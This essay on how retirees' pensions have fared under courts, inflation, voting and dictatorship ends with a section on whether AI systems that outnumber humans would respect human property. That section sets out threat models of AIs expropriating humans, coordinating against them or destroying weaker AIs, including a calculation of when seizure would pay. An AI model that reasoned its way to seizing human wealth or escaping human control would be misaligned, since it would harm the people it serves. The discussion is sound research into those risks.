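The Council of State's ruling *ΣτΕ (Ολ) 2287/2015* (2015) applied only from its publication, according to its headnote. People who had already sued could still claim for earlier months. Refunding every retiree would have been expensive, and the judges took the state's lack of cash into account.

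The government kept paying the reduced pensions anyway. In May 2016, parliament passed a new law that set main pensions at their level at the end of 2014, which kept the 2012 cuts in place. The court accepted this in 2019, and the Council of State's *ΣτΕ Ολ 1439/2020* (2020) confirmed that the cuts had been constitutional since 12 May 2016. The state therefore owed money for the 11 months in which it had ignored the first ruling.

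In 2020 the Greek government repaid €1.4 billion. A labour expert quoted in European Pensions' *Greek govt could owe pensioners billions after historic cuts ruled unlawful* had estimated that it might owe €3 billion, more than twice as much. The refund left out supplementary pensions and the two extra payments. According to Nextdeal, retirees who accepted it gave up any future claim to either. Retirees who had not sued by June 2015 got back part of their losses for 11 of the 91 months from January 2013 to July 2020.

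Retirees gained far more when parliament repealed planned cuts than they did from this refund. In 2017 parliament approved further cuts that would have lowered 1.4 million main pensions by an average of about 14%. It repealed them in December 2018, a few months after the loan programme ended and days before they were due to take effect in January 2019. Kangur and colleagues estimate that the cuts would have saved about 10% of national income over 20 years, compared with a refund of almost 1%.

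In 2019 the court secured one lasting gain by ordering higher supplementary pensions and better terms for people with long careers. To help pay for this, parliament abolished a 13th monthly payment that it had restored less than a year earlier, so some retirees lost money to fund other retirees' gains.

### Latvia, Romania and Portugal

In July 2009, during a deep recession and under pressure from its lenders, Latvia cut pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners who were still working. Its Constitutional Court struck down the cuts that December, and the state had to repay what it had withheld. The judges accepted that a state may reduce pensions in a crisis, but found that parliament had not properly considered gentler alternatives or given people time to adapt. They also ruled that an agreement with lenders could not override constitutional rights.

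In 2010 Romania's Constitutional Court blocked a planned 15% pension cut, so the government raised value-added tax from 19% to 24%, which spread the burden across consumers generally. If shops passed on the full increase, a retiree who spent her whole pension on taxed goods lost about 4% of its purchasing power rather than 15%.

Portugal's 2012 budget suspended the 13th and 14th monthly payments for public employees and for many pensioners. In July the Constitutional Court ruled that this treated people unequally, because private-sector workers had not made a comparable sacrifice. But it let the government keep the savings for 2012, since the year was half over and repayment would have endangered the deficit target. The next budget raised income tax steeply for everyone.

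In 2013 the Portuguese court struck down another suspension of holiday pay but allowed a temporary levy on larger pensions. That December it blocked a cut of about 10% to civil-service pensions, and in 2014 it rejected a permanent levy. Both later rulings relied on legitimate expectations, the principle that people who have planned around existing law deserve some protection from sudden change. A government could therefore reduce the incomes of better-off retirees temporarily but could not easily make the reduction permanent.

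How quickly the courts ruled seems to have mattered as much as legal doctrine. The Latvian court ruled less than six months after the cuts began, when full repayment still cost the scheme covering most retirees less than one month's pensions. The Greek court ruled on the country's 2012 cuts about three years after the first of them took effect. By then a full refund would have cost far more, and the judges limited the repayment.

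### Is a pension property?

In 1960 the US Supreme Court decided that a pension is not property in the ordinary sense. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid contributions for 19 years and was drawing a pension when the government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party. A 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported on such grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), Nestor argued that the government had taken his property in violation of the Fifth Amendment.

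Nestor lost his case, *Flemming v. Nestor*, by five votes to four. Justice Harlan wrote that recognising "accrued property rights" would deprive the scheme of the flexibility it needed to respond to changing conditions. Congress had also reserved the power to change the law. Under the ruling, Congress still may not take away pensions in a completely arbitrary way, but a cut that applied to everyone because the scheme was short of money would almost certainly be allowed.

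Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1980 that claims to a statutory pension are property under the constitution, because people have earned them through substantial contributions of their own and depend on them for a living. Parliament may still reduce them to keep the scheme working, if the reduction is suitable, necessary and not excessive. Later judges left open whether this protection covers future yearly increases. German retirees therefore have more protection against an outright cut than against smaller yearly increases, which can cost them just as much over time.

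The European Court of Human Rights also treats a pension as a possession once the law grants it, but does not guarantee any particular amount. It asks whether a reduction has a legal basis, serves a public interest and strikes a fair balance, so that no one bears an excessive burden. In 2004 it ruled for Kjartan Ásmundsson, an Icelandic seaman who had lost his entire disability pension. A rule change had ended the pensions of 54 of the 689 pensioners in his position, while most of the others kept theirs in full.

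In 2013 the same court rejected complaints about Greek cuts from 2010 and Portuguese cuts from 2012, because the losses were partial and both countries were in serious financial trouble. A government is therefore less likely to lose in this court if it takes a little from millions of retirees than if it takes everything from a few dozen. The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a separate treaty, found in 2012 that the combined effect of the Greek cuts violated that treaty, but it had no power to make Greece repay anyone.

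These tests protect retirees better against unfair or careless cuts than against large ones. They also work best for small groups, whose refunds a state can easily afford. Latvia is the main exception among these cases, because its court protected almost all retirees at once.

### Russia's unpaid pensions

Russian retirees lost much of their income in the 1990s, although parliament never voted to reduce their pensions. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and pension increases lagged behind. When prices rise by 20% a month and a pension increase arrives three months late, a retiree can buy about 42% less by the end of the delay.

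Inflation had slowed by 1996, but many firms were not paying their contributions, and the state fell months behind on pensions. It cleared most of the backlog in 1997. Retirees had kept their full legal entitlement, so a ruling in their favour could only have confirmed a debt the state already admitted. Late payment is also easier for a government to defend than a cut, because it can promise that the money is coming.

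### The American shortfall of 2032

American retirees face a cut that needs no vote either. In the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), the trustees of the public pension scheme project that its retirement fund will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032. Income would then cover 78% of the benefits set by law, falling to 62% by 2100. Someone due $2,000 a month would get $1,560 at first. The fund was paying 62.3 million people at the end of 2025.

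Social Security has spent more than its income since 2021 and has drawn on its reserves to cover the difference. It may not borrow and, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Social Security Trust Funds* (2026), may not pay out more than it has. If Congress does nothing, pensions will be paid in full until the reserves run out, then cut to what the scheme's income can cover. The House, the Senate and the president must agree to change the law, which normally protects pensions from repeal but will then make it harder to prevent the cut.

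In *Social Security's Finances*, testimony for the Congressional Budget Office, Dahl (2026) expects a larger gap than the trustees do. Her figures imply a benefit cut of 7% in the 2032 fiscal year, when the fund would still cover most payments, and an average of 28% a year from 2033 to 2036. Retirees with little other income would have to reduce spending at once. Younger people would generally gain, because they would have time to save more and would benefit from lower government debt and higher wages.

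No law specifies how the government should make the cut. It could reduce every payment, or it could pay full pensions late, as Russia did. If it paid late and had 78% of the money it needed, it would be more than two and a half months behind after a year. Retirees would still be entitled to the rest and could sue for it, but it is unclear where a court would find the money if Congress had not provided it.

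Congress has several ways to prevent this. The Congressional Research Service reports what it would take to keep the retirement and disability schemes solvent together for 75 years:

| | Starting in 2026 | Starting in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the 12.4% payroll tax | 4.25 points | 4.90 points |
| Or cut to all current and future benefits | 25.2% | 28.5% |

For a worker earning $60,000, the tax increase starting in 2034 would be $2,940 a year, and her employer would pay half. Congress could instead tax earnings above the current limit of $184,500, or combine smaller tax increases with a less generous benefit formula. Merging the retirement fund with the better-funded disability fund would delay the shortfall by less than two years, until the third quarter of 2034, when income would cover 83% of benefits.

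Exempting current retirees from cuts made many earlier reforms easier to pass, but it cannot close the gap in time. Suppose that 6% of the people drawing a pension in any year are new. Paying them nothing would save roughly 6% of spending in the first year, when Congress would need to save 22%, so people other than new retirees have to cover most of the shortfall in 2032. The 1983 reform took money from current retirees as well as workers for much the same reason.

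Congress could also let the scheme use borrowed money. Ma (2026) suggests that lawmakers will be tempted to do so because it avoids both a tax increase and a benefit cut. Dahl estimates that full pensions would cost 5.4% of national income in 2036, compared with 3.8% if the scheme could spend only its own income. Official budget forecasts already assume full payment, so a law allowing the borrowing would not increase the projected deficit.

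Congress has recently made the problem slightly worse. A tax law passed in July 2025 reduced the scheme's revenue from income tax on pensions, partly by giving people over 65 a temporary extra deduction. The trustees' outlook worsened mainly for other reasons, including a cut in their birth forecast from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. But the law suggests that Congress is not preparing to cut retirees' incomes by a fifth.

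American retirees therefore have weak legal rights but a strong political position. Many Greek retirees had stronger rights and still lost more than a fifth of their pensions. Greece's lenders set the terms, and retirees could not vote them out. The United States borrows in its own currency and does not depend on a rescue loan. If heavy borrowing pushed up prices, American pensions would rise too, because the law links them to prices. Congress would have to change that link before inflation could erode American pensions as it did Russian ones.

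## What happened where retirees were few or had no votes?

The American scheme that faces a shortfall in 2032 had 159 workers paying in for each beneficiary in 1940, when it first paid monthly pensions. By 2025 it had about 2.6, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026). Few retirees anywhere have cost each worker as little as those of 1940, yet by 1950 someone who had retired in 1940 had lost more than 40% of her pension's purchasing power.

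### American pensions at their cheapest

The table's figures for workers per beneficiary come from the Social Security Administration's *Ratio of Covered Workers to Beneficiaries*. The next column divides the same number of workers by the census count of people aged 65 and over. The contribution rates combine the worker's and employer's shares and, from 1960, include disability insurance.

| | Workers per beneficiary | Workers per person aged 65 and over | Cost to each worker of a pension worth half the wage, % of wage | Actual contribution rate, % |
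|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 159.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1960 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 8.4 |

Ageing did not cause the fall from 159 to 3.7. About nine million Americans were over 65 in 1940, but the scheme had only 222,000 beneficiaries, and some of those were widows and children. To qualify, people had to have worked in jobs the scheme covered, and it had collected contributions only since 1937. Most older people lived on wages, savings, help from their families or old-age assistance, a means-tested benefit. The ratio is high in a new scheme because few people have qualified for a pension yet, so it is a poor guide to how many old people the country has.

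Congress gave most of the gain from the high ratio to workers and employers. The 1935 law would have raised the combined contribution rate from 2% to 6% by 1949, but Congress cancelled the increases in eight bills, according to *Financing Social Security, 1939–1949*. Several of the measures from these years in the Congressional Research Service's list of Social Security laws are general tax acts, and one is a resolution about tariffs. The Senate Finance Committee argued in *Fix Rate of Tax Under Federal Insurance Contributions Act* (1944) that the scheme did not need a higher rate in 1945 to stay solvent. This was hardly in doubt, because there were 42 workers per beneficiary in 1945.

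Meanwhile, the 1939 benefit formula stayed the same while consumer prices rose by about 75% and wages rose even faster. In 1950, Congress raised the average retired worker's benefit from about $26 a month to $46. Spread over 16.5 workers, the extra $20 came to about $1.20 a month each, or less than $15 a year. By 1949, the cancelled contribution increases were saving a worker earning $2,500 a year and her employer a combined $100 a year. Congress could have protected pensions from inflation throughout the decade and still given workers most of that saving.

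Low cost was therefore not enough to protect these retirees. The median-voter account explains this case somewhat better, because the scheme had only 1.1 million beneficiaries in 1945, so few votes depended directly on its pensions. But tens of millions of workers were contributing and expected a pension later, and they did not get Congress to act either.

### Why Congress became generous in 1950

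The 1950 increase mostly made up for inflation. An elderly couple who had been getting $42 a month now got $77.30, according to the Social Security Administration's *OASI Beneficiaries Under Old and New Benefit Levels*. That was 84% more in cash, but it bought only about 5% more than $42 had in 1939. Nobody received back payments for the years in between.

Congress later raised benefits by 15% in 1970, 10% in 1971 and 20% in 1972. These increases totaled 52%, while prices rose by little more than a tenth. By then there were fewer than four workers per beneficiary. Over these three decades, pensions lost value while they were cheap and gained value as they became expensive, the opposite of what one would expect if cost per worker determined benefits.

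Cost still mattered in that Congress could raise pensions immediately and leave most of the bill to later workers. By the Social Security Administration's count, the 1950 law added 9.8 million people to the number covered in an average week. Most of them would contribute for years before drawing a pension, so the increase needed a contribution rate of only 3% at first. The law scheduled a rise to 6.5% from 1970, and the actual rate that year was 8.4%.

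This arrangement was very attractive to workers close to retirement, as Browning's argument implies. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Social Security Act Amendments of 1950*, people who retired once the law was fully in effect would get $50 to $55 a month, about $25 more than the old average. A 60-year-old worker earning $3,000 a year and her employer would together contribute $480 from 1950 to 1954, which the extra pension would repay in about 19 months. A 20-year-old worker faced decades of rising contributions.

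But a worker of 60 would have gained from a similar law in 1945, so her interests do not explain why Congress waited. In *The Farm, the City and the Emergence of Social Security*, Caucutt, Cooley and Guner (2007) offer a longer-run explanation of why voters wanted a pension at all. In their model, farmland passes from parent to child and gives old people an income. While most people farm, the median voter is a middle-aged farmer who wants no pension. As city wages rise above farm earnings, young people move away and give up their claim to the land, until the median voter is a city worker who wants a pension. This fits the decline of the American farm population to 23% of the total by 1940. It cannot explain why the turn came in 1950, since most Americans had left farming well before then.

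Organised pressure is another possible explanation. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed paying $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within a month. Millions of people signed petitions or joined local clubs. Historians disagree about how much this pressure shaped the 1935 law, but the movement was much weaker by 1950, when retirees got their first large increase. The movement may have had an indirect effect, because its supporters also campaigned in the states for more generous old-age assistance.

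Until about 1951, that assistance went to more older people than Social Security did and paid them more on average, without requiring any contributions. Workers had little reason to value a pension that was worth less than the benefit for people who had never paid in. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security at the Midcentury* describes a growing conviction in Congress that contributory insurance had to remain the foundation of the system. The agency's *Public Assistance* reports that when Congress raised pensions, the number of people on public assistance and the cost of supporting them changed almost immediately.

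Unions and some large employers also had reasons to want higher Social Security benefits. In 1949 Ford agreed to guarantee long-serving workers $100 a month in retirement, including Social Security, so each dollar Congress added to the benefit saved Ford a dollar. Of these explanations, the rivalry with old-age assistance and the company pension deals fit the date best. The interests of workers near retirement better explain why the increases continued for another two decades.

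### Poor relief for people without votes

England supported many of its old people long before they could vote. The Poor Law of 1601 made each parish responsible for people who could not support themselves, and local property owners and tenants funded this through a tax called the poor rate. Until 1918, men who took relief lost their right to vote in parliamentary elections, and women could not vote in them at all. Even so, according to the Economic History Society's *Employment, retirement and pensions*, many old people received a weekly "pension" of about 2s 6d (2.5 shillings) at home. This was called outdoor relief because recipients did not have to enter a workhouse.

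In *The Decline of Social Welfare*, the historian Thomson (1984) concluded from surviving lists of recipients and payments that these allowances were worth much more, relative to other people's incomes, than British state pensions in the 1980s. Elsewhere he estimated that a payment of 2s 6d or 3s equalled 60 to 100% or more of the income available to a younger working-class adult.

Hunt (1989), in *Paupers and Pensioners*, rejected the comparison and argued that modern pensions were higher even relative to average working-class incomes. Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure a pension against income per adult or against a worker's whole wage. For example, a farm labourer might earn 10 shillings a week and have a wife and three children. Thomson counted a child as 0.45 of an adult, so the family had the equivalent of 3.35 adults, with about 3 shillings for each. A pension of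 2s 6d was worth 84% of that income per adult, but only 25% of the labourer's wage. The 84% figure is better for judging whether an old woman lived as well as her neighbours, while the 25% figure is the one to compare with a modern replacement rate.

The choice of measure also affects trends. Britain's basic pension for a single man rose from 20% of average manual earnings in 1951 to 33% in 1981–82, according to figures Hunt cites. But it hardly changed on Thomson's measure, because income per person rose faster than wages as families had fewer children and more wives had jobs.

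Hunt also found that Thomson gave inconsistent figures for the share of old people who received relief, ranging from about a quarter to 55%. Half of old people may therefore have received nothing. The payment was not always enough to live on. One 70-year-old man in Yorkshire got a shilling a week on top of the 1s 6d he made by selling yeast.

From about 1870, central government officials and charities campaigned against outdoor relief. They urged local boards to offer the workhouse instead and to make adult children pay for their parents. Within a few years, the number of people on outdoor relief fell by roughly a third. The number of old people had not noticeably grown, and about one person in 20 was over 65. The campaigners objected to relief on principle as well as to its cost, and people who depended on relief could not resist by voting.

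How much the remaining recipients lost is less certain. Thomson compared pensions with rural incomes up to 1863 and mostly with urban ones afterwards. If a town worker with the same family earned 20 shillings, this switch alone would cut the relative value of a 2s 6d pension from 84% to 42%. Hunt points out that the relative pension was much higher in Thomson's one later rural example, a Bedfordshire village in 1903, than in his urban ones. The number of people getting relief certainly fell, but the relative value of their payments may have fallen less than Thomson thought.

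In 1908 the British Parliament introduced a tax-financed pension of up to 5 shillings a week for poorer people from the age of 70, about twice the usual relief payment. Most people of that age were women, who still had no vote, so politicians were not competing for the votes of most recipients. They may have hoped to win over working men who had parents to support or who expected to need the pension themselves.

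### Pensions under dictatorship

Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2004), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990 and did not find the differences in economic and social policy that voting theories predict. Under those theories, votes protect pensions, so dictatorships should have smaller ones.

In an earlier paper, *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin compared pension spending in 90 countries, scoring each from 0 for the least democratic to 1 for the most. Pension spending as a share of national income was 3.7 percentage points higher in fully democratic countries than in fully undemocratic ones. But democracies were also richer and had older populations. Once they adjusted for income per person, the share of people over 65 and the continent, spending was about 0.9 points lower in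 democracies, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

They also tested whether a larger old population raises pension spending more in democracies than in dictatorships, as it should if old people gain influence through elections. They found practically no difference. Democracies were also more likely to exempt earnings above a ceiling from contributions, which fits poorly with Tabellini's theory that retirees and low earners vote together for redistribution.

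These results have several weaknesses. Few countries switched between democracy and dictatorship in the period, so the comparison is mostly between countries that differ in many other ways. The spending data leave out military pensions, which may be a larger part of the total under military rulers. A dictator might also copy the pensions of neighbouring democracies to avoid a revolt, in which case foreign voters would be influencing his country's pensions. And many poor people may not vote even in a democracy. Mulligan and colleagues read Lindert's data for 1880 to 1930 as showing hardly any gap in pension spending between democracies and other countries, but higher spending in democracies where more people voted.

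The most serious problem is that total spending does not show who gets the money. Suppose 10% of people are old in each of two countries, and both countries spend 5% of national income on pensions. One pays every old person half the average income, while the other pays the full average income to half of its old people and nothing to the rest. The two countries would look identical in the regressions.

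Later research suggests that dictatorships use pensions to keep the support of powerful groups. Grünewald (2021), in *From Benefits and Beneficiaries*, studied each country's first pension law and found that democracies covered a larger share of people, while dictatorships promised higher replacement rates. She argues that a dictator needs the support of only a few important groups. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017), in *The Autocratic Welfare State*, used data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s and found that dictatorships were as likely as democracies to have pensions but covered fewer people. They also found that dictatorships with pensions were less likely to collapse. Soldiers, officials and industrial workers can threaten a government even where there are no elections, and a pension gives them a reason to want it to survive.

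### Young countries today

Most countries with few old people also have few pensioners. About half the world's older people had a pension in 2014, according to an International Labour Organization (ILO) report that Grünewald cites. The ILO more recently estimated that about 80% have one, but less than a quarter do in low-income countries. Many workers there have informal jobs and do not pay into a pension scheme, so a country can have ten people of working age for each old person and still have very few contributors.

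Governments can avoid this problem by paying pensions out of general taxes, but these pensions are often tiny. From 2007 to at least 2025, India's central government paid poor people aged 60 to 79 a pension of 200 rupees a month. By 2025, that was about 1% of average income per person. India has about eight people aged 20 to 64 for each person over 65. People over 65 make up about 7% of the population, so paying each of them a fifth of average income would cost roughly 1.4% of national income.

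Older Indians can vote, and in some states parties compete for them. Andhra Pradesh raised its own pension to 4,000 rupees in 2024, after the winning party had campaigned partly on that promise. India therefore has one pension of 200 rupees and another 20 times as large, with similar numbers of workers per old person. Electoral competition seems to explain the difference better than cost does, although one state is only weak evidence.

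South Africa's government used to pay old people different pensions depending on their race. Black South Africans began to receive tax-financed pensions in the 1940s, but they could not vote in national elections, and their pensions were only a fraction of those paid to white people. The gap narrowed from the 1970s, and the government closed it in 1993, a year before the first election in which everyone could vote. Most of the improvement came before black pensioners had the vote, during years of unrest in which the government was trying to appear more legitimate, though by 1993 it also knew that the election was coming. Today's means-tested pension is worth a little under a quarter of average income per person, much more than in most young countries.

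### Few, powerless, or a future self

These cases involve three different conditions that are easily confused: whether retirees are few compared with the people who pay for them, whether retirees have any power over the government, and whether the people paying expect to draw the same pension one day.

| | Many payers per recipient? | Recipients could vote? | Did payers expect to draw it themselves? | What happened |
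|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940s | Yes, very many | Yes | Yes | Inflation took over 40% of the pension's value |
| United States, 1950–72 | Fewer each decade | Yes | Yes | Large increases |
| England, before 1870 | Yes | No | Poorer ratepayers might | Small but common allowances |
| England, 1870s | Yes | No | Poorer ratepayers might | Many people lost outdoor relief |
| India, central pension | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | About 1% of average income |
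| South Africa, black pensioners before 1994 | No | No | White taxpayers did not | Far below white pensions, but rising from the 1970s |

Retirees cost little to support when they are few, but in these cases the low cost did not make anyone want to support them. This is consistent with the earlier model with political weights. American workers in the 1940s could have protected pensions for about a dollar a month each, and the Indian government could have raised its pension tenfold at modest cost.

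People can also have power without a vote. Black South Africans could strike and protest, and a dictator's officials could desert him. The English poor of the 1870s could do much less, and they lost support more suddenly than anyone else in the table. But they had received it for generations before that, with no votes and little power to threaten anyone. Their relief depended on what ratepayers thought they owed to the old, and it shrank when influential people changed their minds.

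A worker who expects to draw the pension she pays for has a selfish reason to keep it generous, unlike one who supports it only because retirees are few or out of a sense of duty. But her self-interest may not protect people who have already retired. An American aged 45 in 1945 could let inflation erode current pensions and hope that Congress would raise them before she turned 65. Congress did raise them in time for her, but too late for many of the people who had retired in 1940.

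## Would AI systems that outweigh humans support them as retirees?

The retirees in every case so far relied on other humans. Several writers have asked whether humanity could one day retire and live off an economy in which AI systems do nearly all the work. They point out that today's retirees produce little and could not defend themselves by force, yet mostly keep their homes, savings and pensions.

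### Where the comparison comes from

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of individual human brains that could work for wages and copy themselves. He expected them to multiply until wages fell close to the lowest amount any capable upload would accept, so ordinary people would need other income. He compared the fear that uploads would take everything by force to a fear that our children would take over and refuse to pay for Social Security. He thought such revolts were rare because people who attack one group cannot know which group will be next, and members of different groups work together and make friends.

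Hanson later applied this reasoning to retirees in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Everyone else could agree to get rid of today's retirees and save the cost of supporting them. But such an agreement is hard to organise, so there would have to be enough victims to make it worthwhile. It would also make the next such agreement easier, which gives everyone more to fear. Retirees have friends and relatives everywhere, so they would hear of the plan early and could fight back or suggest another victim. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson says he put the comparison to about 70 retired people, many of whom still thought that only empathy protected them.

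Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which calls uploads "ems", describes it as "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans "become the retirees of this new world". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage at length in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Humans would have owned everything the em economy grew from, so they could live on land, shares and patents. Hanson admits that, while workers expect to become old, ems would not expect to become human. But ems would retire too, and retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways to retired humans.

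Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has extended this last point to AIs that are not copies of people. He argues that they would also grow old in a sense, because better systems would replace them, so they would not want a norm of taking wealth from the old.

### Assadi's argument

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes the fullest version of the argument. He works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, and he wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. His reasoning runs as follows:

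1. Complex economies need secure property, because people stop working and investing if others may take what they earn.
2. AIs that can own property under the same law as humans will build up wealth that depends on that law.
3. AI progress continues after human work has lost its value, so newer AIs make older ones obsolete as well.
4. An AI that foresees this expects to live off its property one day, as humans already do.
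5. If AIs seized human property, they would set a precedent for taking everything from owners who are no longer useful.
6. AIs that expect to become obsolete therefore oppose the seizure. Any AIs that do not expect this may still go along with them, because they employ or trade with the others.

Assadi illustrates the first step with Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take that property, and he thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. He also told Daniel Filan, in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation probably explains only part of the fall.

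How much working AIs would have to fear later AIs before they left human wealth alone depends on how much humans own. Suppose that working AIs own half of all wealth, humans own 20%, and seizing the human share costs nothing. Each working AI would become 40% richer. If it cares only about what it will own once it is obsolete, the seizure is a mistake only if it creates more than a 29% chance that later AIs will take everything from it. If humans own just 2%, a chance of about 4% is enough to make the seizure a mistake. By this reasoning, humans would be safer if they owned a smaller share.

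The argument also depends on there being many AIs. A single system that could do everything by itself would have no successors or trading partners to worry about. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", rapid self-improvement that might produce such a system, at 5 to 10%. He also assumes that AIs remain imperfect at coordinating, because AIs that could make completely reliable agreements could promise to spare one another and still rob humans. He doubts that they will coordinate that well, partly because neural networks are too opaque for one AI to verify another's intentions by inspecting it.

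Finally, AIs have to enter the human legal system gradually. Assadi compares this with Amazon, which has far more sophisticated methods than a man selling ice cream on a beach but does not rob him. He finds the case of Tasmania most worrying. British colonists there shared no legal system with the islanders, killed many of them and sent the survivors to a penal colony.

Assadi told Filan, "I don't want to rest too much on human retirees as an analogy". People have norms about old age that AIs may not share, and he would rather rely on AIs' interest in secure property. He estimates the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5 to 10% even if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

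In a related proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that if AIs can make contracts, humans and AIs will gain more from repeated trade than from fighting. This requires humans to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think human labour will keep some value for longer than many people expect. Assadi's argument is meant to work even if human labour has no value, which makes it the closer parallel to retirement.

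### Could AIs draw the line at humans?

Filan objects that stronger AIs have a reason to keep paying weaker ones as long as the weaker ones do some useful work. All the useful AIs could then agree to take property only from those who contribute nothing. Assadi replies that a useful AI will one day be useless and still own property, so it would be agreeing to have that property taken.

That is a good answer if AIs decide whom to protect based on usefulness, but they could use another criterion. They could protect every AI, or everyone who has ever worked in the AI economy, and leave out humans. Assadi thinks AIs are more likely to form alliances that include humans, or to split into rival groups of AIs, unless humans make the division between humans and AIs important by denying AIs rights.

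Pension history is less reassuring, because people have often protected their own future pensions while excluding others. For decades, South Africa paid black pensioners a fraction of what it paid white ones. The United States stopped paying pensions to people it had deported for former Communist Party membership, such as Ephram Nestor, but kept paying everyone else. White South Africans had no reason to expect the same treatment as black pensioners, and few American workers expected to be deported. These cases involved pensions rather than private property, but they are evidence against the idea that mistreating one group will reliably frighten the rest.

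Filan similarly argues that people kill pigs for food without worrying that future AIs will follow their example. Assadi answers that pigs cannot respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat humans. AIs, by contrast, would know from the start that successors were coming.

Alternatively, AIs might never become obsolete because engineers keep upgrading them. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan answers that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas the human brain did not evolve that way. If he is right, humans might be the only ones who ever retire.

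Assadi then relies on the sixth step of his argument. In Filan's example, the best AIs are 60% of the workforce and never become obsolete, weaker AIs are the other 40%, and humans do no work. If the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. But the best AIs could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which human conquerors have never been able to do. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own hardware first. He adds that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so the best AIs would have to rebuild any they destroyed. Neither Assadi nor Filan has much evidence, and they agree that it is unclear how easily AIs could destroy their own hardware.

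It is also unclear why an AI would want to retire. As Filan says, a developer would rather build an AI that does not want to stop working. An obsolete AI might still want its wealth to serve its goals, but if its successor has the same goals, the older AI can hand the wealth over and gains nothing from a norm that protects idle owners. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if AIs' values drift from one generation to the next, as he expects, because older AIs would then have a reason to keep their property.

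If AI progress had a foreseeable end, the last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear. The generation before it would foresee this, and the norm could unravel like a pension with a known end date. Assadi replies that fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing even after science was finished, so AIs suited to one period could still become obsolete in the next.

### A small risk, repeated many times

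In *The Age of Em*, ems (computer emulations of human brains) think so fast that they experience millennia in one human year. Caplan objects that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance of it happening within a human year would be around 40%. That works out to about 100 generations a year. At that rate, humans would have a 37% chance of keeping their property for two years and an 8% chance of keeping it for five.

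In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He expected the em era to last only a year or two and said he could tell readers little about what would follow. Caplan was not satisfied, because his calculation put the danger within the em era itself. He asked Hanson what was wrong with the calculation.

The calculation is correct if each generation faces an independent 0.5% risk. But Caplan chose 0.5% as an illustration, and the true risk might be zero. Suppose there is an even chance that the norm is completely secure and an even chance that it carries a 1% risk per generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5% on average, but the chance of expropriation is 32% over 100 generations and eventually levels off at 50%, while in Caplan's version it keeps rising towards 100%. Even 50% is a large risk, and humans would avoid it only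 if the norm were almost perfectly secure.

The objection also applies to Assadi, although his argument doesn't require AIs to live so fast. It does require AI generations to keep replacing one another, so that each fears becoming obsolete, and every new generation is another chance for the norm to fail. Filan worries that one seizure could lead to more, since AIs would have less reason to respect a norm that others had already broken. Assadi accepts this possibility but suggests that AIs might police one another to prevent it.

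Caplan himself does not expect any of this to happen, because he thinks ems are extremely unlikely and that anyone who did build them would copy the most docile workers.

### Owners who lost their position

AIs could respect every human property right and still leave humans with little influence. In a blog post, Beren compares humans in an AI economy with the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats began with most of the capital and control of politics but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence.

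Beren gives several reasons. The most profitable investments shifted from land to factories and railways. New companies often grew from a small loan and their own profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy a share. Landlords could not take the whole gain through higher rents, because the factory owner knew much better than they did how much a site was worth to him. Even today, someone who invests in a broad share index owns almost nothing of the newest companies until they have grown.

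Small losses of this kind add up when an economy grows fast. If human wealth grew by only 50% each time total wealth doubled, then after ten doublings humans would be 58 times as rich as before, but their share of wealth would have fallen from 100% to less than 6%. Beren accepts that people might live much better during this decline than they do now.

Caplan thinks humans would remain in charge, just as shareholders control a company without working in it. Beren answers that shareholders already have limited control, because managers know more about the business and care more about it than an investor who owns small pieces of many companies. Owners would have even less control if their managers were AIs that thought faster than humans.

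A better reply to Beren is that factory owners grew rich from profits they could keep, while AIs might have little left to save. In Hanson's 1994 essay, competition pushes uploads' wages down towards the cost of living, and much of what they earn goes to repay the investors who funded their creation. Humans could then keep most of the wealth. But that would weaken Assadi's argument, because AIs that own almost nothing have little to lose if property becomes insecure, and humans who own almost everything are more tempting to rob. His argument is strongest when AIs are rich, which is also when Beren expects humans to have lost most of their influence.

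### Owning assets and relying on a promise

Hanson, Assadi and Beren mostly imagine humans living on assets they own. As with a tax-financed pension, people who no longer work would then live on what others produce. But an owner keeps her shares and receives her dividends unless someone interferes, whereas a pensioner needs other people to keep paying taxes every year, under rules that they may later change.

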